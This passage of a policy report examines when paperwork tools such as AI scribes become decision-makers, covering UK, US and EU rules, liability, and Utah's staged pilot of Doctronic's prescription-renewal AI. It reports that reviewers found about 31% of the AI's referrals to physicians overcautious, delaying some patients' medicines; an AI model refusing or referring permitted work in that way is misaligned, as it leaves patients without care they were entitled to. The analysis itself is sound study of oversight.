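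The FAA oversaw both ETOPS and MCAS. Under ETOPS, an airline that wanted to fly a route 150 minutes from an airport knew it needed permission, because the limit was a number. MCAS had no similar limit that would have made Boeing ask again before changing it. Boeing introduced the software as a minor modification, then changed it partway through certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes the FAA would probably have required a safer design if it had been more involved. New functions in AI scribes look more like MCAS than ETOPS in this respect, because they can arrive in an update or through a manager's target.

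Whether people can contest a tool's output probably affects how long the harm lasts, but it doesn't explain which tools did harm. Passengers had no say in ETOPS or MCAS, and only MCAS ended in disaster. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after the first crash, which was still too late for the second, but the prosecutions based on Horizon went on for about 13 years. Wrongful convictions are harder to notice than a plane crash because the prosecutor sees a thief getting caught, and the defendant may be the only person who knows otherwise.

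Errors in paperwork usually resemble Horizon's. Mrs Ellis may be the only person who could notice that her breathlessness is missing from the note, and if she complains, the practice could dismiss it as a misunderstanding. Asylum seekers never see the AI summaries of their interviews, so they can't complain about errors in them.

### Why five cases can't settle it

Horizon and MCAS are famous because they went badly, and ETOPS is a standard example of success. Cases chosen for their outcomes can't show how often widening a tool's job goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 organisations gave a tool a bigger job without testing it again, and five of them caused a disaster. Only those five would get inquiries, so a reader of inquiry reports would conclude that skipping the tests is nearly always disastrous. The rate in this example is one in 200, which may still be far too high if the disaster is a plane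 crash.

Inquiries also work with hindsight. Investigators who know that an aircraft crashed will look for a safety assessment that nobody updated, but they might find similar gaps in the assessments of many aircraft that never crashed. A fairer study would start with every tool of one kind in use on a given date and record which ones took on new jobs, and on what evidence, before counting the harm.

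The possible causes are also hard to separate with so few examples. The Post Office both ignored evidence of errors and made Horizon's data very hard to contest, so we can't tell from that case which failure mattered more. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims, such as that widening a tool's job always ends badly or that following the approved process is enough. They also show how particular failures happened, which can help people who recognise the same conditions in their own organisation.

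Of the five, only Draft One uses generative AI. COMPAS produces a statistical score, Horizon and MCAS are conventional software, and ETOPS is a set of rules for aircraft. The failures at Boeing and the Post Office don't depend on the technology, since any organisation can describe a large change as minor or deny errors that its staff know about. The success of ETOPS may be harder to copy. An engine shutdown is easy to count and hard for the crew to miss, but a sentence missing from a clinical note may leave no trace, and nobody yet has a comparable rate for such omissions.

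## Where does the law draw the line between paperwork and a decision?

The law has no simple test for whether software only does paperwork or takes part in a decision. Under the ETOPS rules, by contrast, an airline could tell from a map whether a route needed the FAA's permission. Medical device rules mostly go by what the maker says the tool is for, while data protection law and some rules for public bodies go by the effect the output has when people use it. An AI scribe that its maker describes as a paperwork tool can still have a large effect on what happens to a patient.

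### What the maker says the scribe is for

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance on how this applies to scribes. Under the guidance, the intended purpose depends on the maker's instructions, labels and advertising rather than the underlying technology, so using a large language model doesn't by itself make a scribe a medical device.

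The guidance works through nine examples, including these seven.

| What the maker offers | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| A transcript of the consultation | No |
| A summary for the clinician to check | No |
| A draft letter or discharge summary | No |
| Clinical codes matched to terms that somebody said aloud | No |
| A summary, advertised as one that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
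| A summary with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| An agent that files transcripts and orders tests without a clinician | Yes |

The plain summary and the one advertised as guiding diagnosis come from identical software, but there is some logic to treating them differently. A company that tells doctors its summaries will guide their diagnoses invites them to rely on the summaries that way, and it should have evidence that they can. But doctors may rely on a summary just as heavily when the company claims less for it.

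A disclaimer doesn't exempt a company from the rules. In the "insights" example, the maker warns users that the feature isn't meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis, but the MHRA still treats the product as a medical device.

The exemption for codes is for products that don't deduce diagnoses, and a scribe that turns "a bit of wear and tear" into a code for osteoarthritis is deducing one. But the MHRA also says that outputs the maker didn't intend don't in themselves give a product a new purpose. The scribe would therefore be a medical device if its maker designed it to make such deductions, but a fault that produced the same code wouldn't make it one by itself.

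Users can't turn a scribe into a medical device by misusing it, so the GPs who told Derksen and colleagues that their scribes helped with diagnosis didn't change the products' legal status. The MHRA expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse, but the law firm Bristows points out in its commentary, *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, that the agency has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device. Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a failure to restrict the software as an implied medical claim, but that is only one possible reading.

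How a medical device is checked depends on its class. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest class, declare for themselves that they meet the rules, but an outside body has to certify anything in Class IIa or above. The MHRA puts a scribe in Class IIa if it gives clinicians decisive information to rely on for a diagnosis, such as the probability of a disease.

### The Royal College of Physicians' objection

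NHS England had taken a much stricter view. Its April 2025 guidance treated generative AI that summarises as a "high functionality medical device", according to Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*. Bristows calls this reading contentious and says it effectively made every scribe a medical device. Suppliers needed Class I registration to join NHS England's approved list. NHS England revised its guidance on the day the MHRA published its own, and Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* reports that the list now requires registration only where applicable.

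The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that AI scribes do more than transcribe, because they also select what is important enough to include. It calls them "inference machines" and argues that when a summary informs a diagnosis, the software is providing "decision support in all but name". It also complains that companies selling similar products could face different rules depending on how they market them.

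The college is probably right that summaries influence decisions, since a few words from a triage nurse seem to have affected doctors' testing for blood clots. But much of its objection is to the statute, which defines a device by its intended purpose, and the MHRA couldn't have replaced that definition in a guidance document.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also reports a complaint that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. Experts told the journal that scribes compress the recording before transcribing it, discarding sound classed as inessential. If so, even the first step isn't pure copying. But this matters only if the discarded sound contained something the transcript needed, since phone calls and music files lose sound in the same way.

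The technology industry welcomed the change. The trade association techUK argues in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that most scribes are administrative tools and that treating them as devices was "always a cautionary, interim position". Bristows adds that the uncertainty was holding up adoption. These points are reasonable. techUK also argues that an AI scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm shouldn't face identical requirements. This argument is weaker because the requirements already differed under the old arrangement, in which a Class I scribe needed no outside certificate.

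The old rule also achieved less than the college implies in its objection. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of the UK market in November 2025, found 118 AI scribes, only nine of which explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. Registration didn't mean that anyone independent had compared a scribe's notes with recordings, but it did require the maker to report serious incidents to the MHRA. Losing that reporting duty matters most, because so little is known about how often scribes harm patients.

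Some safeguards don't depend on whether a tool counts as a medical device. Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* notes that an NHS clinical safety standard, DCB0129, applies either way, and techUK notes that hospitals can still insist on buying only registered devices. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, began an investigation around the time the guidance came out, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

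### A doctor who could check

In American law, a doctor's ability to check clinical decision software helps determine whether it is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software isn't a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional or give them recommendations. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation.

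These criteria probably never apply to a plain scribe, because the same Act separately exempts administrative software and electronic records. They matter once a scribe makes suggestions, such as ordering a blood test for heart failure.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, relaxed its interpretation on 6 January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had been wary of software that gives one recommendation instead of several options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions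 with no basis in the statute and held back useful products.

The change makes sense when there is only one proper option, since adding worse options wouldn't help anyone. But Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and a doctor who sees one suggestion has nothing to compare it with.

A larger weakness is that the legal standard is whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether the doctor does. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' test could read every patient's message, and they still missed most of the planted errors. A maker could meet the FDA's criterion by displaying its reasons on a screen that hardly anybody opens.

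### The EU's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act lists uses for which an AI system is normally "high-risk" and so subject to duties on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. They include deciding who gets public benefits or health services, prioritising emergency patients and helping to examine asylum claims, but not drafting ordinary clinical notes. A clinic's AI scribe could still be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed outside certification, but Bristows says the EU has yet to give definitive guidance on when scribes are devices.

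Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if its maker can show that it does one of these things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The reasoning is that such systems don't materially influence the outcome. Makers assess this themselves, document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can challenge the assessment and fine a company that misclassified its product to avoid the rules.

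The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Software that predicts which benefit claimants are likely to commit fraud is profiling them, so it stays high-risk however small its part in the decision. A summary of what somebody said usually isn't profiling, but it might be if it included a judgement of whether an asylum seeker was believable.

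The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of where the exemption ends. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and doesn't seem to have finalised it. Even a final version wouldn't bind the courts.

Under the draft, software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits is exempt, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Software that summarises an interview with an applicant is exempt if the official was present and can check the summary. But a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk. So is software that flags applications for investigation or ranks people waiting for home care, even if a person makes the final decision.

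The Commission treats queues sensibly, recognising that priority affects when people get help and whether they get it at all. Its exemption for summaries is harder to defend. The Commission insists that a maker can't escape the rules simply by requiring a person to be involved, yet it exempts the summary largely because an official reviews the reports. If officials rely on the summary and skip the reports, that reason no longer holds.

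Under the draft, the procedural exemption also doesn't cover software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because such labels are value judgements. Summarising involves much the same judgement, though less visibly, because the model leaves out material it rates as less useful.

The draft deals better with tools whose use expands. A summariser loses its exemption if it forms part of a larger system, such as an AI agent, whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The European Commission also warns that a hospital or council can take on the maker's legal duties if it changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes the tool high-risk. Under the MHRA's approach, by contrast, a user's new purpose does not change the product's status.

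These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, only one of which had been published by then.

### When a score is already a decision

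EU data protection law takes a different approach, as a German loan dispute showed. A lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ after getting information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

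Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that no such decision had taken place, because it had only calculated a score and the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also worried that borrowers would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to. The judges in Eric Loomis's case couldn't explain his COMPAS scores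 either.

It isn't clear how far this applies beyond scores. A summary doesn't predict anything, and the person reading it usually has other evidence. Someone challenging a decision would probably need to show that officials follow the summary almost regardless of what else is in the file.

Cases in which the summary was wrong would be better evidence than frequent agreement, which wouldn't be enough because a careful official would also agree with an accurate summary. Suppose a summary omits the incident on which an asylum claim depends, although the incident is in the transcript. If officials refused nearly all such claims but granted similar ones with a complete summary, they would be drawing strongly on the summary. Nobody seems to have published figures on this.

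### How much a person has to do

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers add detail through regulations.

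European data protection authorities gave more concrete advice in 2018, when the UK was still in the EU. They said that a token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

When a significant decision is solely automated, British law gives the person affected a right to information about it, a chance to contest it and a review by a human. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data. Organisations therefore have a good reason to say that a person was involved. The Home Office instructs asylum caseworkers to read all the evidence, which should be enough to count as human involvement if they do it.

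The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but it does have rules for particular bodies. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies then have to test the system, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. A tool stays in this category even if a human oversees it, whereas under the British Act a decision with enough human involvement doesn't count as automated. The American approach seems better suited to paperwork tools, because a person nearly always signs off on their output. However, the memo gives no measure of when an output becomes a principal basis for a decision, and it doesn't cover private clinics.

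In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient first. This rule comes fairly close to banning what patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing with nH Predict.

### Six seconds on Mrs Ellis's note

Suppose the scribe's summary leaves out Mrs Ellis's breathlessness, and her GP signs it after looking at it for six seconds. The maker advertises the scribe only for summarising. In the spring a second GP reads the note, sees a knee problem and doesn't examine her heart. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to these events.

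| Rule | What it depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA guidance | The maker's claims | Not a medical device |
| US device law | Whether the software only keeps records | Not a medical device |
| EU AI Act | Whether the use is listed or the scribe is a certified device | Probably not high-risk |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the second GP draws on the note | Probably not an automated decision |
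| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision | A human decision, made by the second GP |
| US federal memo, at a veterans' hospital | Whether the note was a principal basis for the decision | Arguable |

The six-second signature makes almost no difference to how the law applies. The device rules and the AI Act classify the scribe before any doctor uses it, and the data protection rules concern the decision in the spring, months after the doctor signed. The signature also helps the note pass as human work, because the second GP sees a colleague's record and has no particular reason to think a machine wrote it.

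The result could be different if the reader never meets the patient. Suppose an official in an EU country refuses Mrs Ellis home care after reading an AI summary of her medical reports for six seconds. Under the Commission's draft, the summary is preparatory work and the summariser is exempt from the high-risk duties, because its maker intends officials to review the reports. But a court that extended the SCHUFA ruling to summaries might find that the official drew so strongly on this one that it counted as an automated decision under a different EU law.

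### Who is liable for a signed note?

The person who signs is the first to answer for a mistake. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell hospitals that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before relying on it for patient care. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that American clinicians are in much the same position. Brady found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warns that this "doesn't mean there are zero". It is therefore uncertain how a court would treat a six-second review.

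In England, Mrs Ellis would have to show that her GP fell below the standard of a reasonably competent GP and that this caused her harm. Signing a note without reading it properly would be hard to defend, and the record system may have logged how long the note was open. But the omission that delayed her treatment could also weaken her claim, because she would have to prove that she mentioned the stairs when the note leaves them out and the practice may have deleted the recording.

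If she won, the GP probably wouldn't pay personally. A state-backed scheme covers negligence claims against NHS GPs in England, and hospital trusts are generally liable for their staff's mistakes. The professional regulator could still investigate the GP.

Suing the supplier would be harder. Mrs Ellis has no contract with it, and the company would reply that it told the GP to check every draft. British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software sold on its own. A new EU directive explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient there would still have to show that a defect caused the injury, although courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

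The Royal College of Physicians fears that, with fewer scribes regulated as devices, clinicians and trusts will carry more of the responsibility. This is plausible, but the effect is mostly indirect because device status doesn't by itself make a company pay for a patient's injury. It requires the company to monitor its product and report serious incidents, and those records could help a patient show that the GP wasn't the only one at fault.

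A practical reason to give suppliers more of the liability is that a supplier can fix a fault for all its users at once, whereas each GP has to notice it separately in every note. Hospitals can negotiate over who pays when a draft is wrong without waiting for the law to change. In its letter, NHS England advises them to secure contractual rights to audit a scribe's performance and manage changes to it, including when the supplier updates the AI model, but doesn't tell them to make the supplier share the cost of harm.

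## What would staged deployment with real checkpoints look like?

A hospital with a contractual right to audit its AI scribe still has to decide what to check and which results would stop it from giving the software more tasks. A checkpoint is a stated test that a tool must pass before anyone widens its use. Many organisations plan to expand AI in stages, but few have published the tests for moving from one stage to the next. Utah has published its tests for software that renews prescriptions, and its pilot has produced some results.

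### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 an AI service called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that a patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside state rules so that a company can test a product like this.

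The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the contract, describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks" that could be subject to lighter regulation. But the list of drugs covered includes blood thinners, antidepressants and heart drugs, and wrongly renewing some of them could seriously hurt a patient. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

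The contract set out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Utah has since made it harder to leave the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move on. This is an improvement, because 250 good renewals of allergy tablets are poor evidence about blood thinners. But 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious-error rate as high as 1.2%.

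In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a colleague also reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of patients to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

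The 97% that Doctronic quotes is flattering because the extra review covered only cases where a physician had disagreed with the AI, so it could raise the score but not lower it. Doctors do disagree with each other, and according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, they agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the AI recommendations they were judging may have influenced them. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

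In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the next phase should begin.

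The pilot was still in its first phase in August. Nonalgorithmic reports that by the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600. That share is far below 72%, probably because many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation. If only completed requests count, and the medicine groups are the nine classes in the contract, at most two groups could have reached 250. The checkpoint seems to be holding, but as a result Utah has learned little about how the software performs when no doctor checks first. The contract's first year ended in October, and in mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

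While the tool was running, Utah also narrowed its scope by removing two drugs from the list. One was butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The other was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, so it was an odd choice for routine renewals.

Meanwhile, the state has approved more ambitious uses. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots approved by October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Waiting until Doctronic had left its first phase would have been more cautious.

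But Utah's rules for AI that starts new treatments are much stricter than Doctronic's original contract, which named measures such as agreement with physicians but set no passing scores. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a case it is required to refuse. Any severe injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and full physician review then resumes immediately.

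### Before anyone relies on a draft

A hospital could introduce a scribe in a similar way, starting with a written list of permitted uses. Mrs Ellis's practice might allow notes of face-to-face consultations but exclude telephone calls, diagnosis codes and suggested diagnoses. Writing the list would take a few hours. The practice could then compare it with the software's usage logs each month to detect scope creep, such as GPs asking the scribe for a diagnosis.

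The practice should also list who will rely on the notes, including other GPs, physiotherapists, coders and insurers. Utah has tried part of this with Doctronic, which has to tell pharmacists which prescription renewals came from its AI. A pharmacist can send any of those renewals to a physician. A scribe's referral letter could carry a similar label and give the physiotherapist a way to report a mistake.

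The next step is a silent trial, in which the scribe drafts notes that nobody uses while clinicians keep writing their own. Reviewers then compare both sets of notes with the recordings. This would show whether the scribe's notes contain more or fewer errors than the clinicians' notes, before any patient depends on the scribe. If each comparison took 20 minutes, 200 visits would take about 67 hours. Clinicians would also have to wait a few more weeks for help with their notes.

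Most published comparisons of AI scribes with human note-takers have used simulated visits. Doctronic's proposal cites a company study that is closer to a silent trial. In 500 real urgent-care video visits, the company's AI and the clinicians chose matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time. That is useful evidence about urgent care, but renewing prescriptions is a different task.

### Once clinicians start signing

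After the silent trial, the hospital should keep comparing a random sample of notes with recordings. Auditors should see both the AI's draft and the signed note, so they can tell which errors the clinician corrected. Auditing is the most expensive part of the programme because somebody has to listen to each sampled visit. The auditors should come from another department or hospital and have no stake in the result.

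Asking physicians to rate their own drafts, as the University of California, Davis did, takes much less time. Taylor and colleagues report that the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, and at that speed all 356 ratings would have taken under four hours. But these ratings can't replace the audit, because they leave out errors clinicians miss.

Software could help auditors look for omissions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model to predict which sentences in a hospital record a clinician would include in the summary of a patient's stay. The software flags the highest-ranked sentences that an AI summary leaves out. The process costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. In a test on 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags for each summary, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 as meaningful omissions.

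A version for clinic visits would need its own training and testing. It would also learn clinicians' habits, so it may ignore passing remarks about stairs if doctors rarely write them down. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of notes and use the software to find extra ones.

Planting errors in the drafts tests whether clinicians are reading them. Biro and colleagues did this in a simulated inbox, and Anthropic tested programmers with planted commands, but there seems to be no published example from a live clinic. Airports similarly add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A hospital would have to hold each altered note until the clinician had responded, then restore the correct text before anyone could act on it. Each test might take two minutes, but the hospital would first have to build a system that can't accidentally release a false drug dose. Clinicians may resent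 being tested, so the hospital should use the results to judge the review process, not to discipline individuals.

Tracking edits and review times takes little work if the supplier provides the data. Taylor and colleagues propose watching for increases in both heavily edited and completely unedited notes, which could mean that the scribe has got worse or that clinicians have become less careful. But because of technical problems, their supplier could provide editing figures for only about one note in eight. A hospital should test this data feed before it signs the contract. AHRQ also recommends adding AI categories to incident reports and comparing a tool's real performance with the supplier's figures. A hospital can't tell from any of these measures why editing has changed, so it should run a larger audit after an unusual month.

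Measuring later decisions is harder. The hospital could give the scribe to different clinics at randomly chosen times, as the Wisconsin trial did with individual clinicians, and compare billing levels, referrals, tests and return visits. Most of the data already exists, so the hospital would mainly need an analyst's time. One hospital could detect a change in a common outcome such as billing, but probably not in a rarer one such as missed heart failure. Even Utah has postponed most of its outcome measures. About three months into the pilot, the office acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

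### New functions and stopping

Utah's permission covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. A hospital could approve AI tools the same way, so that an AI scribe with a good record on notes would still need a new silent trial before it suggested diagnoses. Small updates would need less testing. The hospital could run the same 100 recordings of simulated visits through each new version and look for errors that the old one didn't make.

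A tool should be retested even if only its level of caution changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some of its referrals overcautious. That may well help patients, but the cases physicians have already reviewed were handled by the more cautious version. The amount of checking can also decrease. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a review of 10% of cases, while the contract requires physicians to review all 1,000. At 10%, they would miss about nine in ten of the errors that a full review would find.

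A stopping rule should name the result that triggers it, what happens next and who is responsible. A hospital might use rules like these:

- If a scribe's error seriously harms a patient, clinicians stop using it for that kind of visit until the medical director has investigated.
- If clinicians catch fewer than half of the planted errors that could cause serious harm, the hospital adds no new functions and reviews how they check drafts.
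- If the supplier changes the AI model without notice, clinicians go back to writing their own notes until the new version has passed the test recordings.

These rules are useless if the hospital can't manage without the scribe. The hospital could test this by switching the scribe off for one day every three months, losing that day's savings.

### An audit plan for 10,000 notes a month

In the Hawaii pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users cut their time on notes from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment. A hospital that saved the same 1.51 minutes per note on 10,000 notes a month would save about 252 hours, and this plan would use 50 of those hours. The times per item are assumptions, and the 15 minutes allows for a nine-minute recording and both versions of the note.

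| Monthly task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare random notes with recordings | 100 | 15 | 25.0 |
| Do the same for difficult visits, such as those with several speakers | 50 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Get a second opinion on notes with suspected errors | 50 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Plant errors and explain them afterwards | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Review editing data and incident reports | | | 5.0 |
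| Total | | | 50.0 |

The audit would take about 20% of the time the scribe saves. But if the scribe saved only 23 seconds per note, as Nabla did in the UCLA trial, the hospital would save 64 hours a month and the audit would take 78% of them.

After three months, auditors would have checked 300 random notes. If 31% of the drafts had errors, auditors could estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. If 5% had an error that could cause serious harm, they would expect to find about 15 and could put the true rate at roughly 3% to 8%. The 300 planted errors would let them estimate the share clinicians catch to within about six points. These samples are large enough to detect a badly performing scribe or a careless review process.

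This much checking isn't enough to detect rare harms. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 3,000 notes and find them all clean. That would take 750 hours, about three months of the larger savings, so hospitals would have to pool their audits and incident reports.

The full audit doesn't need to continue every month. If the hospital cut it to 15 hours a month after the first three months, auditing would take 285 hours in the first year, which is 9% of the time saved at the Hawaii rate or 37% at the UCLA rate. Further full audits after major updates would add to that total. At 37%, the time saved would be a weak reason to buy the scribe, though reducing doctors' exhaustion might still be a good one.

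### Cost, privacy, thresholds and delay

This audit would take too much time for a small practice to do alone. A practice that produces 500 notes a month would save about 12.6 hours a month at the Hawaii rate, and checking 300 notes would use up six months of those savings. But 20 such practices with the same scribe could share the plan above for 2.5 hours each. A regional buyer could organise the shared audit or make the supplier pay an independent auditor. Pooled results would hide a practice whose doctors never read their drafts, so each practice would still need its own editing data and a few planted errors.

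Recordings are a more serious problem, because patients tell doctors things they wouldn't want a stranger to hear. The audit needs only 150 recordings a month, or 1.5% of visits, so the hospital could select those and delete the rest immediately. In the Hawaii pilot, the supplier deleted recordings after 30 days, which leaves enough time for an audit. Patients there consented verbally to the scribe, but a hospital should ask separately about auditing. Some patients will refuse, and they may be the ones discussing abuse or addiction, where a mistake in the note could be especially harmful. Auditors could use actors to test the scribe on those conversations.

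Thresholds are partly arbitrary. Nothing important changes between 94% and 95% agreement, and chance affects which systems pass. In a test of 250 cases with a pass mark of 95%, a system whose true agreement rate is 94% would pass about a quarter of the time, and one whose true rate is 96% would fail about a fifth of the time. A sensible rule would require more cases when the result is close to the pass mark.

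But choosing the threshold after seeing the results would be worse. If Utah applied its newer 95% standard to Doctronic's results, the software would fail on the 91% figure and pass on the 97% one. The state therefore needs to decide in advance both the threshold and how to count agreement. It also needs to allow for cases where the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong.

The strongest objection is that delay hurts people too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures come from a company that sells a solution, but the problem is real. Doctronic also points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If Mrs Ellis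 renewed one of her remaining tablets through the software, it would have to ask about her symptoms, and she might mention that she is breathless on the stairs.

Utah's slow start probably harms patients less than this suggests, because they can get renewals while physicians are still checking them. Overcautious referrals affected about 9% of the reviewed cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit, so for most of them a referral is an inconvenience. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state's view that such caution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That seems right for now, though some patients may give up and go without their medicine.

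A year's delay in using a tool that could find untreated heart failure could lead to deaths. In that case, the hospital should run the trial quickly, let randomly chosen clinics use the tool from the start, and decide in advance what result would justify giving it to every clinic early. A waiting period is hard to defend if nobody uses it to collect evidence, because patients go without the benefit and the hospital learns nothing.
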